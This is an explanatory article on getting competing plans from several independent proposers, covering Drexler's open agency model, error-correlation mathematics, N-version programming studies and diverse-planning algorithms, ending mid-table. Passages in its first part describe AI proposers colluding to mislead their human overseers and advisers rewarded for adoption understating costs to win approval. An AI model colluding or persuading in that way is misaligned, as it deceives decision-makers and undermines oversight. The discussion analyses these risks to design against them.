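# Generating diverse alternative plans from multiple independent proposers

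## Asking several proposers for competing plans

In planning with several proposers, people or AI systems each draw up a plan for the same goal, and somebody else chooses among the plans. Governments and engineering organisations have long done this with human teams. Doing it with AI became practical once language models could draft an extra plan in seconds.

A decision-maker, the person or body responsible for the choice, states a goal and its limits, such as a budget. Several proposers each return a plan, but they don't choose among the plans or carry them out. An evaluator, which may be a program, a model or a person, then scores, checks or ranks the plans. The decision-maker picks one, and other people or systems carry it out.

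In this example, a coastal town floods most winters. Its council is the decision-maker, and four proposers, working separately, have given it these plans. All the figures are invented.

| Plan | Cost (millions) | Share of yearly flood damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 90 | 80% |
| Restored wetland | 40 | 45% |
| Buying out the lowest streets | 60 | 50% |
| Pumps | 70 | 40% |

If the council had asked only the proposer that suggested pumps, it would have had a plan that looked reasonable and no hint that a wetland would avoid slightly more damage for 30 million less.

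### Drexler's open agencies

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a version of this arrangement for advanced AI in a short 2023 essay, *The Open Agency Model*. He presented it as an alternative to the picture that had dominated discussion of AI risk, in which a single powerful agent has its own goals, makes plans internally that people may be unable to read, carries them out itself, and may be deceiving people.

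In an "open agency", people give goals as prompts to various generative models (models that produce text, images or designs on request), which return a variety of plans. Separate mechanisms compare the plans. Task-limited agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, under a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors watch the results and guide revisions.

Much of the argument rests on the fact that users discard most of what generative models produce. Rejecting a plan wastes only the time spent reading it. A proposer can therefore be wrong fairly often without doing damage, provided a later step catches the bad plans, and Drexler adds that a poor explanation is itself a good reason to reject a plan. He recommends the arrangement for work such as building a factory or developing a drug, where many skills have to come together over time. A single agent may do perfectly well at tasks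 that call for fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game. His small-scale example is travel planning, where the system suggests itineraries, the traveller picks one, and only the reservations remain to be made.

An earlier version of the idea appears in Drexler's (2019) book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which described advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks. Drexler observed that people who develop complex systems already seek and compare multiple proposals, send them to independent reviewers and have adversarial teams test them. He argued that AI systems could fill all of these roles. In his sketch of an engineering design service, one part turns a client's request into a technical specification, and the core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints.

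The report also addresses the worry that competition will force people to hand over their decisions to faster machines. Drexler grants the point for missile defence and financial trading, where a slow human loses. But strategy unfolds over months or years, and for those decisions he replies, "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." Even a hurried decision-maker could scan a menu of options and choose quickly. In a talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) deliberately chose the uncomfortable example of a commander weighing the effect on enemy forces against civilian deaths and international opinion. He said the commander would not want a system to guess the right balance, and would ask for good options at several balances.

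Drexler had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, written four years after the report, he noted that language models had instead turned out to be a single general technology that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that general agents now looked easier to reach than he had thought. The open-agency essay accommodates this change by separating the roles but allowing large, arbitrarily capable models to fill, in principle, any or all of them. The same model may propose the sea wall in one run and criticise it in another. A later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares this division of roles to human institutions, in which planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers compare them and operational units carry out bounded tasks. It has competing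 models generate the plans and humans, advised by other AI systems, choose among them.

### How a language model can return more than one plan

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. During training, the model predicts the next fragment across huge collections of text, and after each prediction an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more likely. To write a plan, the software picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the plan is complete.

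The software can choose each fragment at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives. Suppose that after the words "The town should build a" the model gives "wall" a probability of 60%, "levee" 30% and "park" 10% (these figures are also invented). In ten runs on the same prompt, about six will continue with "wall", three with "levee" and one with "park". Because each fragment becomes part of the input for the next, an early "park" tends to shape the rest of the plan.

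Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities the software uses to draw each fragment. If the model gives fragment *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the software draws it with a probability proportional to *p*ᵢ raised to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the three words come out at about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at *T* = 2 at about 47%, 33% and 19%. As *T* approaches zero, the software picks "wall" practically every time. Raising the temperature makes both unusual and nonsensical plans more likely, because the formula lifts every unlikely fragment whether or not it leads to a sensible plan. Different wording doesn't guarantee a different plan either, since two runs can share hardly a sentence and both recommend a wall.

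Prompting is the other easy source of variety. Drexler suggests that the prompt for a planning model, the text it starts from, might contain goals, budget constraints, and sketches or precedents for the kind of plan wanted. It can also assign a persona, such as a hydrologist or the town treasurer. Post-training, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights. After the first pass over large text collections, developers train the model further on worked examples, or on ratings and rewards for its answers, until it behaves as they want. If two groups post-train the same model differently, the resulting models will behave differently. Models from separate training runs, usually by separate developers, can differ even before post-training.

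*Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* lists training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting as ways to diversify capable models. These methods can clearly produce different outputs, but it takes testing to find out how much the resulting plans differ and whether their mistakes differ too. The answers may vary by method.

### The error claim and the tradeoff claim

Advocates claim that asking several proposers for competing plans has two separate benefits. The first is that different proposers will make different mistakes, so at least one plan is more likely to be good. The second is that the differences between the plans will show the decision-maker what they would give up by choosing each one.

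The error claim is about coverage, the probability that at least one plan in the set is good enough. Suppose each of three proposers fails on one task in five. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together on one task in 125. If they always fail on the same tasks, the council receives three bad plans one time in five, which is no better than using a single proposer. Real proposers fall somewhere between, and shared errors can remove most of the gain. Drexler considered the argument that very capable agents would converge, through shared knowledge and objectives, until several of them amounted to one. He replied that developers of task-focused services can naturally produce diverse and independent systems. This establishes that diversity is available, but a council that consults several systems won't necessarily get it.

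Suppose all four proposers in the flood case took their tide heights from the same outdated record. Every figure in the right-hand column of the table would then be wrong, probably in the same direction, and comparing the plans with each other would not reveal the error.

Besides coverage, the council needs an evaluator that can tell good plans from bad ones, at least more often than chance. The error claim depends on this evaluator because a good plan helps only if someone picks it.

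The tradeoff claim doesn't require any proposer to be wrong. All four flood plans could be sound and accurately costed, and the council would still learn something by seeing them together. It could rule out the pumps, because the wetland costs less and avoids more damage. The other three plans are non-dominated, meaning that no plan is at least as good as any of them on both criteria and better on at least one. Going from the wetland to the sea wall costs another 50 million and avoids another 35 percentage points of the damage. Whether that is worth it depends on what else the town needs the money for, which the table doesn't show.

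This is close to Drexler's reason for asking for sets of options. People's preferences may not reduce to a known, consistent formula for scoring every outcome, so an adviser should offer different combinations of costs, benefits and risks, and apply this same test of non-dominance to them. This works only if the plans differ in something the decision-maker cares about and their figures are comparable and honestly reported.

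A proposer's honesty depends partly on how developers reward it. If they reward it for the flood damage the town avoids, the proposer of the sea wall scores only when the council builds the wall, so training will favour whatever gets the wall built, including understating its cost. Drexler's remedy is to reward an adviser for how good the result would be if the client took the advice. Let *V* be the value of a plan if the council adopts it, and *P* the probability that it does. An adviser that maximises *P* × *V* can gain by persuading the council, whereas one that maximises *V* alone cannot, because *V* does not depend on *P*. The remedy assumes that somebody can measure *V* without relying on the adviser's own account, which may take decades for a sea wall.

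Either claim can hold without the other. Five independent estimates of how high a sea wall should be would reduce error but show no tradeoff. Five proposers who relied on the same wrong tide record could still lay out the choice between concrete and marsh clearly. If one proposer prices a sea wall at 90 million and another prices the same wall at 140 million, at least one of them has made a mistake, which the reader should find. But if one proposes a wall and another a wetland, there may be no mistake to find, and the reader has to decide what the town values. A bare list of plans doesn't show which kind of disagreement the reader is facing.

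### Early objections

One early complaint was that picking one plan from a list conveys only a few bits of information about what the chooser wants. Others were about the structure itself.

Critics pointed out that a system of many parts can drift as a whole even if each part is sound. Companies full of decent people do harm that none of them chose, and fishing crews who each act reasonably can together deplete the fish stock. They also doubted that splitting up the work makes goals easier to change, since corporations and states strongly resist changing theirs, and they saw no reason why a single agent could not also have a time limit and a budget.

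A flood-planning system could drift toward one kind of plan even if its developers make defensible choices. Suppose the evaluator checks plans against the last ten years of damage records, and the developers periodically retrain the proposers on the winning plans. Walls show results quickly, while wetlands take years to grow in, so the evaluator would tend to favor walls. After a few rounds, the proposers would return mostly walls, and the council would have less choice among its five plans than it thinks.

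Drexler had conceded the general point in 2019, when he wrote that coupled AI services might develop unintended and potentially risky agent-like behaviour and called for study of the conditions that avoid it. The 2023 essay relies on independent monitoring and incremental steps. Those are sensible precautions, but the essay doesn't test whether they would catch a slow drift of this kind, so the objection remains unanswered.

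Another worry is that capable systems might collude to mislead the humans who are supposed to be playing them off against each other. Drexler answered that collusion is harder when the actors are many and dissimilar, when they make single decisions mostly out of each other's sight, and when one defector can spoil the scheme. The opposite conditions make collusion easier, especially if all the actors know that those conditions hold. He argued that ordinary good design already tends to make collusion harder, because several proposers compete, any one of several critics can expose a misleading plan, and each system works on its problem as a fixed copy with no memory of earlier rounds.

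Sceptics replied that systems able to predict each other's reasoning might cooperate without communicating. Drexler's report had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that such capable systems would also infer that some of the others were unlike them and had adversarial roles, and would recognise joint deception as risky. Neither side had experimental evidence, and the answer probably depends on how alike the systems are. One model can fill every role, but four runs of it under four personas have the same training history, and Drexler lists similar histories among the things that make collusion easier. The shared history is also a reason to expect all four to make the same mistakes.

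## When independent proposals reduce error

When proposers share mistakes, a council gains less from consulting several of them, and how much less depends on what it wants. It may want a figure, such as the highest tide to plan for, and average several estimates. It may need any flood plan that stays within budget and keeps the hospital dry. Or it may want the best plan anyone can draw up. A formula that fits the loss in one of these cases gives wrong answers for the others.

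### A more accurate average or vote

Averaging estimates helps because some of their errors cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, cite Francis Galton's 1907 example, in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses varied widely, but the median was within 0.8% of the true weight. If *n* estimates are right on average, have unrelated errors, and each has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, their average has a typical error of σ/√*n*, so averaging nine estimates cuts the typical error to a third.

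Related errors cancel less. Let ρ be the error correlation between any two proposers. The variance of the sum of their estimates contains *n* terms of σ², one for each proposer, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each proposer paired with each other proposer. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average, (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. The average is therefore only as precise as the average of

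*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. This is the effective number. It comes from survey statistics, where several people from one household tell a pollster less than the same number of strangers would. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to repeated answers from one language model. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. For nine proposers it works out as follows.

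| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of nine proposers | Ceiling, however many proposers | Typical error, compared with one proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 91% |

If estimates have a correlation of 0.4, a council that averages a thousand of them does no better than if it had averaged two or three independent ones. The average will be even less accurate if the estimates are all off in the same direction, as with the outdated tide record, because averaging reduces only the scatter around their shared mean.

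The classic result for votes is a theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each of *n* voters (*n* odd) chooses between two options, independently of the others, and is right with probability *p*. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* above *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as voters join. With *p* = 0.6, nine voters are right 73% of the time and 101 voters about 98%. If *p* is below one half, adding voters does harm: at *p* = 0.4, nine voters are right only 27% of the time.

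The theorem fails if some questions are harder than others for everybody. Suppose each voter is right 75% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but a very large electorate gets only 75% of the questions right, because the majority picks the wrong answer on the hard quarter. Combining different models can have a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that a model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that the hidden scores of any two models are equally correlated. If each model is right 80% of the time and the scores correlate at 0.5, their formula gives an error rate of about 12% even with unlimited models and the best possible rule for combining their answers.

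### At least one plan that is good enough

Coverage needs only one success. If each of *n* proposers succeeds with probability *s* and their failures are unrelated, all of them fail with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so coverage is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

With *s* = 0.3 and five proposers this comes to 83%, which is a large return on proposers that fail more often than not.

Now suppose that half the tasks are impossible for all five proposers and that each proposer succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Each proposer's overall success rate is still 30%. At least one of the five succeeds on 99% of the possible tasks, but none succeeds on the impossible ones, so coverage is 49.5%. Fifty proposers would raise it only to 50%.

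Bay and Yearick prove that whenever tasks vary in difficulty, coverage from *n* ≥ 2 attempts is below 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, where *s* is the average success rate. The extra successes are concentrated on easy tasks, where the council already has a good plan and another adds no coverage.

The effective number can't replace *n* in the coverage formula, because two sets of tasks can have the same correlation but different coverage. For equally able proposers, the correlation between their successes equals the variance of the success rate across tasks divided by *s*(1 − *s*). In the half-impossible case that is 0.09/0.21, or about 0.43. Suppose instead that all five proposers always succeed on about 15.5% of tasks, and each succeeds about 17% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is again 30% and the correlation again 0.43, but coverage from five proposers is now about 67%, and it keeps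 rising towards 100% as more are added. Coverage depends most on how many tasks no proposer can solve, which can't be determined from a single correlation.

### A better best plan

The quality of many plans is a matter of degree. Suppose an evaluator could score each plan's quality exactly, and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let *m*ₙ be the expected highest value among *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This value grows slowly with *n*, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for a hundred.

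If any two plans' scores have correlation ρ, each score can be split into a part that all the plans share and a part of its own, the same split that Turkmen and colleagues use for their hidden scores:

quality of plan *j* = μ + σ(√ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ).

*U* and every ξⱼ are independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part *U* raises or lowers every plan together, so it has no effect on which plan is best, and over many tasks it averages out to zero. Only the plans' own parts give the council anything to choose between. The expected quality of the best plan is therefore

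μ + σ√(1 − ρ) *m*ₙ.

With eight plans, σ = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the best plan is expected to be about 10 points better than the average one. With independent plans the gain would be about 14. It would take about 28 correlated proposers to match that.

Correlation reduces the gain much less when the council picks the best plan than when it averages estimates. At ρ = 0.5, averaging eight estimates reduces error less than averaging two independent ones, but picking the best of eight plans still gives 71% of the gain from eight independent plans. Picking the best also has no ceiling at 1/ρ, although each extra plan adds less than the one before because *m*ₙ grows slowly.

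By the same formula, more variation in plan quality also raises the expected quality of the best plan. Eight independent plans with an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 have an expected best of 64. If a change of prompt lowered the average to 47 but raised the standard deviation to 15, the expected best would rise to 68. These figures assume that the evaluator always picks the best plan. An imperfect evaluator will capture only part of the gain.

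### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming gave software engineers a practical reason to find out whether people who work separately also fail independently. Separate teams write *N* programs from one specification, a computer runs them all on the same inputs, and a voting program takes the majority output. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Writing *N* versions costs about *N* times as much as writing one, so for decades the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with the method again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

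The calculations behind the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, to avoid filtering out the same faults from all of them.

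Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 student programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

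About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the students had not simply picked up one teacher's mistakes. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

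Majority voting still helped a good deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that trios of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million and a trio on about 40. Multiplying the separate failure rates would have predicted about 1. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs, but would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of about 40. These figures are averages, and some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

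### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections. They complained that the students had followed a casual process and tested too little, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and a colleague also pointed to their own study, in which teams wrote six versions in six programming languages and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

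Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test. Programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, even in unrelated parts of the code, and the vote fails whether or not the faults are identical. The six-language study had not tested statistically whether failures coincided. Its specification was also 64 pages long and set out the algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ. As for quality, the 27 programs failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates.

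Knight and Leveson also cited a later study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs for the study, using a process close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the study reached the same conclusion they had.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, because their data and NASA's tested it, unlike the critics' data. The critics fairly complain that the programs were only a few hundred lines long, although their own were not much longer. Part of the dispute was about a claim that Knight and Leveson never made. They concluded only that failures were not independent for this particular problem, and wrote that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with a larger *N*.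 Later readers still often cited the result as a reason not to use diverse software at all, but the improvement from 700 failures to 40 doesn't support that.

### Why separate work still fails together

Stricter separation of the teams could not have removed the problem, according to a model that Eckhardt and Lee (1985) set out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on *x*. In effect, θ(*x*) is the difficulty of that input. Two programs written in complete isolation both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

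probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the product of the two programs' failure rates, which would be the probability that both fail if their failures were independent. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So programs whose authors never communicated will still tend to fail together, because one program's failure is a sign that the input was hard.

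Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. The effect is larger for the half-impossible planning tasks, where two of those proposers fail together on 58% of tasks. The product of their failure rates accounts for 49%, and the variance of difficulty accounts for the other 9%.

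Even a small excess of shared failures over what independence predicts matters a great deal when the target failure rate is very low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs need seventeen versions to bring the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion, while the formula that assumes independence calls for five. On any input that more than half of the possible programs get wrong, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could show that versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

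### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all programs come from the same pool. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) models teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes, and gives each method its own pattern of difficulty. For two methods, the extra term is the covariance between their patterns, which, unlike a variance, can be negative.

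Suppose proposers using method A fail 50% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and that these rates are reversed for method B. Every proposer then fails 30% of the time overall. If their failures were independent, two proposers would both fail on 9% of tasks. Two proposers using method A both fail on 13% of tasks, but a pair with one proposer using each method both fail on only 5%, which is lower than the rate under independence.

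The same reasoning applies to machinery. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, considers an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Using one electric and one diesel pump at least prevents a power cut from disabling both.

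The theory shows that methods with opposite weaknesses would be very valuable, but not how to find them. Using two programming languages may change how the code looks but leave the hard parts of the problem just as hard. Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch errors in the requirements. For AI proposers, it matters whether a new persona or a separately trained model changes which tasks are hard.

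### When one good plan is enough

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine. In a disjunctive task the group succeeds if one member finds a solution and the others recognise it. In a compensatory task the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors offset each other.

Planning is mostly disjunctive, in that a decision-maker such as the council will build only one of the plans. Plans can seldom be averaged, because half a sea wall and half a wetland together may not protect anyone. Majority voting is also awkward, since two proposers rarely write the same plan. The formulas for coverage and for the best plan are therefore usually the relevant ones, and correlation between proposers does less harm under them.

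Independent proposals most resemble redundant safety systems when plans are easy to check. A program can verify that a delivery timetable reaches every address with the vans available, so one valid timetable among fifty is enough. Some safety systems don't need this check. Littlewood and colleagues describe a plant with two separate protection channels, either of which can trigger a shutdown regardless of what the other does. A council can act on only one plan, so it still needs a way to check the proposals.

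Planning stops being disjunctive when a plan depends on an uncertain quantity, because no one can look at eight forecasts of the highest tide in 2080 and pick out the correct one. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small open-weight models (3 to 20 billion parameters) on rough estimation problems, using teams made up of repeated runs of one model. A single run came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time. In a team of thirty, at least one run came that close 57.3% of the time, but the team's average was that close only 33.4% of the time. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that all runs of a model shared on a given question, so averaging could cancel little of it. Larger models may well do better, and some of the reference answers were implausible.

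When proposers each design a different part of a plan and every part has to work, each added part is one more way for the plan to fail. A town might, for example, need a wall from one proposer, drainage from another and an evacuation route from a third. If five parts each work 90% of the time and fail independently, all five work only 59% of the time.

A real flood plan mixes these kinds of task. The council could average several estimates of the tide and then ask for competing plans based on that figure. The plans would be easier to compare, but any error left in the average would affect all of them. If each proposer made its own estimate, the plans would be harder to compare, but one might be designed for a high enough tide when the others were not.

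## Planning algorithms that return several different plans

For some tasks, a program can write the plans as well as check them. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, have built programs called planners that can search for several plans and measure how much they differ. One common reason for returning several plans is that users often can't say in advance what they want, so a planner may choose a single "best" plan by the wrong criteria.

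### Classical planning

A classical planning task has a list of facts that can each be true or false, and a state specifies which are true. An action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it can be taken), effects that change some of the facts, and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given initial state to a state where the goal is true, with each action's preconditions true when it is taken. The plan's cost is the total cost of its actions.

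Suppose the town has to get sandbags from its depot to the hospital before a storm. Loading requires the truck and the sandbags to be at the depot, and puts the sandbags on the truck. Driving moves the truck. Unloading requires the loaded truck to be at the hospital. If every action has a cost of 1, the plan "load, drive, unload" has a cost of 3, and no plan has a lower cost.

An ordinary planner would stop there. Someone who wants more than one plan can ask for several different things:

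- **Top-k planning** asks for the *k* cheapest plans.
- **Top-quality planning** asks for every plan within a cost bound, such as 10% above the cheapest.
- **Diverse planning** asks for a set of plans that are far enough apart by some measure, often with a cost bound as well.
- **Planning for unknown preferences** asks for a small set that probably contains a plan the user would choose, when the planner knows little or nothing about the user's tastes.

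The best plans for a problem are often nearly identical. If a truck has five independent jobs, it can do them in 120 equally good orders, and a top-k planner asked for ten plans may return ten of those orders.

### Measuring the distance between plans

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, compare plans by their actions, by the states they pass through or by their causal links. If *A* and *B* are the sets of actions in two plans, the action distance is

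1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the share of all the actions used that appear in only one of the plans. It is 0 if the plans use the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. The plans {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} share two of the four actions they use between them, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The plan {e, f} shares nothing with either, so it is at distance 1 from both.

The state measure compares the two plans step by step. It applies the same overlap formula to the facts that hold after each step, giving a difference Δ between the two states. If the longer plan has *k* steps and the shorter has *k*′, the distance is

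(1/*k*) × [sum of Δ over the first *k*′ steps + (*k* − *k*′)],

so every leftover state counts as completely different. Another version assumes that the shorter plan stays in its final state. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and a later action needs it, as loading does for unloading. The causal-link measure applies the overlap formula to the two plans' sets of links.

These measures can give different results for the same pair of plans. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans have no actions in common but pass through similar states, so their action distance is 1 and their state distance is about 0.72. In tests on delivery tasks, requiring plans to differ in their actions usually made them differ on the other measures too. Requiring them to differ in their states or causal links gave action distances less than half as large.

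A set of plans also needs a score, commonly the smallest distance between any two plans or the sum of all pairwise distances. For the plans {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {e, f}, the smallest distance is 0.5 and the sum is 2.5.

The two scores can rank sets in opposite orders. If four plans share four actions and each has three more of its own, every pair is 0.6 apart, so the smallest distance is 0.6 and the sum is 3.6. A second set has two nine-action plans with nothing in common, plus a copy of each with one extra action. Each copy is only 0.1 from its original, so the smallest distance is 0.1, but the sum is 4.2. The sum therefore rates the second set as more diverse, although it contains only two substantially different plans.

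### Different actions, same plan

Padding can produce much larger distances than that. Suppose the truck drives from the depot to the harbour, on to the school and back to the depot before anyone loads it. The plan now has six actions, three of which achieve nothing. It still contains all three original actions, so its distance from the original is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. That equals the distance between {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, but the town has gained no real alternative. The state measure does no better, because the three leftover states alone contribute 3/6.

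A tight cost bound excludes this padded plan, but a bound of twice the lowest cost allows it. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that in some pairs nearly all of the difference came from one plan's extra actions, so they tried requiring each plan to contribute a minimum share. The padded plan fails this test because it includes every action in the original, which therefore contributes nothing to the difference. But if the planner pads both plans with different detours, each contributes about 0.33 to their distance of 0.67, and the pair can pass.

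Plans may also differ in their actions in ways that don't matter to the user. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two fifteen-action plans for moving crates that are identical except that they use different trucks. Nine of the actions name the truck, so the action distance is 0.75. Another pair of plans uses the same fifteen actions but delivers the crates in a different order, and its action distance is 0. The paper proposes comparing plans by when they achieve each part of the goal. By this measure, the plans with different trucks are identical and the reordered plans are not.

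Any fixed measure would probably get some of these cases wrong. Abdelwahed and colleagues count the reordered crate plans as different, but they judge two satellite plans similar even though they photograph the same two objects in opposite orders. The choice of truck also matters a lot if one truck may break down. Nguyen and colleagues mention a similar case, where a system that combines web services needs a backup that is unlikely to fail at the same time as its first choice.

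### How planners find more than one plan

Early diverse planners used the distance between plans to guide the search. Nguyen and colleagues modified a planner that turns the task into a set of constraints for a general-purpose solver. The modified planner finds one plan, then requires each new plan to be at least a distance *d* from every plan already found. An early choice can make it impossible to find later plans that are far enough away, but this method worked better than searching for all *k* plans at once.

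Having the solver make random choices, with no distance constraint, usually produced plans that were much closer together than those from a solver that enforced action distance. On the slowest of six delivery tasks, the random method also took about 102 minutes per plan, compared with 3 minutes for the constrained one. The published comparison exaggerates the difference in distance because it compares the largest distance the constrained search could achieve with an average for the random search.

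Other planners forbid plans they have already found. Michael Katz, Shirin Sohrabi and colleagues built a well-known planner of this kind, called FI. It works in a loop:

1. Find a plan.
2. Rewrite the task so that this plan, and the same actions in any other workable order, no longer count as solutions.
3. Solve the rewritten task, and repeat until there are enough plans or time runs out.

Forbidding the reorderings prevents the planner from returning the same five jobs 120 times. It doesn't prevent it from swapping trucks.

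K* search, which Husain Aljazzar and Stefan Leue developed for finding the *k* shortest paths in a network, avoids starting again for each plan. It treats states as places and actions as roads between them. An ordinary search first finds the lowest-cost route to the goal and records the lowest known cost *g* of reaching each state on the way. Any other road into a state is a detour. If the detour is an action with cost *c* from state *u* to state *v*, it adds *g*(*u*) + *c* − *g*(*v*) to the cost of reaching *v*. Every other route to the goal follows the recorded routes except for some combination of detours, so a plan with detours that add 1 and 4 costs 5 more than the lowest-cost plan. K* lists these combinations in order of increasing cost, and explores more of the network when the part already explored isn't enough to determine which comes next.

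Symbolic search handles whole groups of states at once. The planner SymK expands these groups from the initial state until one contains a goal state, then works backwards to recover a plan. It continues until it has *k* plans. SymK looks for the lowest-cost plans and does not try to make them different from one another.

A common way to get diversity from such planners is to generate many plans within the cost bound, then use the distance measure to extract a varied subset. There are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 plans from 1,000, and no known method finds the best subset quickly in every case. Katz and Sohrabi therefore proposed a greedy method that builds the subset one plan at a time. The subset can only include plans generated in the first stage, so if all of those use one truck, the subset will too.

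### Naming the features that should differ

Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour Planning*, have the user specify how the plans should differ. In their example, a planet-exploring mission must collect a soil sample, a rock sample and an image. The user may care about how many rovers the plan uses and the order in which it collects the three items. With up to two rovers and six possible orders, this gives a grid of twelve cells. Each cell is a "behaviour", and all plans in the same cell count as the same kind.

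Their planner, FBI (short for Forbid Behaviour Iterative), works like FI but forbids a whole cell at a time. It encodes the task and the features as one logical formula and uses a solver to find a plan. It works out which cell the plan falls in, adds a condition that rules out that cell, and runs the solver again. If the user wants more plans than there are reachable cells, it finds further plans in cells it has already used.

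Counting cells can reverse a diversity ranking based on distance. In one comparison of two sets of three plans, the set with the higher action and state distances covered two behaviours, one fewer than the other set.

Abdelwahed and colleagues ran the planners on 1,450 benchmark tasks from 41 domains, limiting each task to 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory. This table shows how many tasks each planner solved, meaning it returned the requested number of plans. A plan's cost is its number of actions.

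| Planner | 5 plans, shortest only | 1,000 plans, shortest only | 5 plans, up to twice the shortest length | 1,000 plans, up to twice the shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
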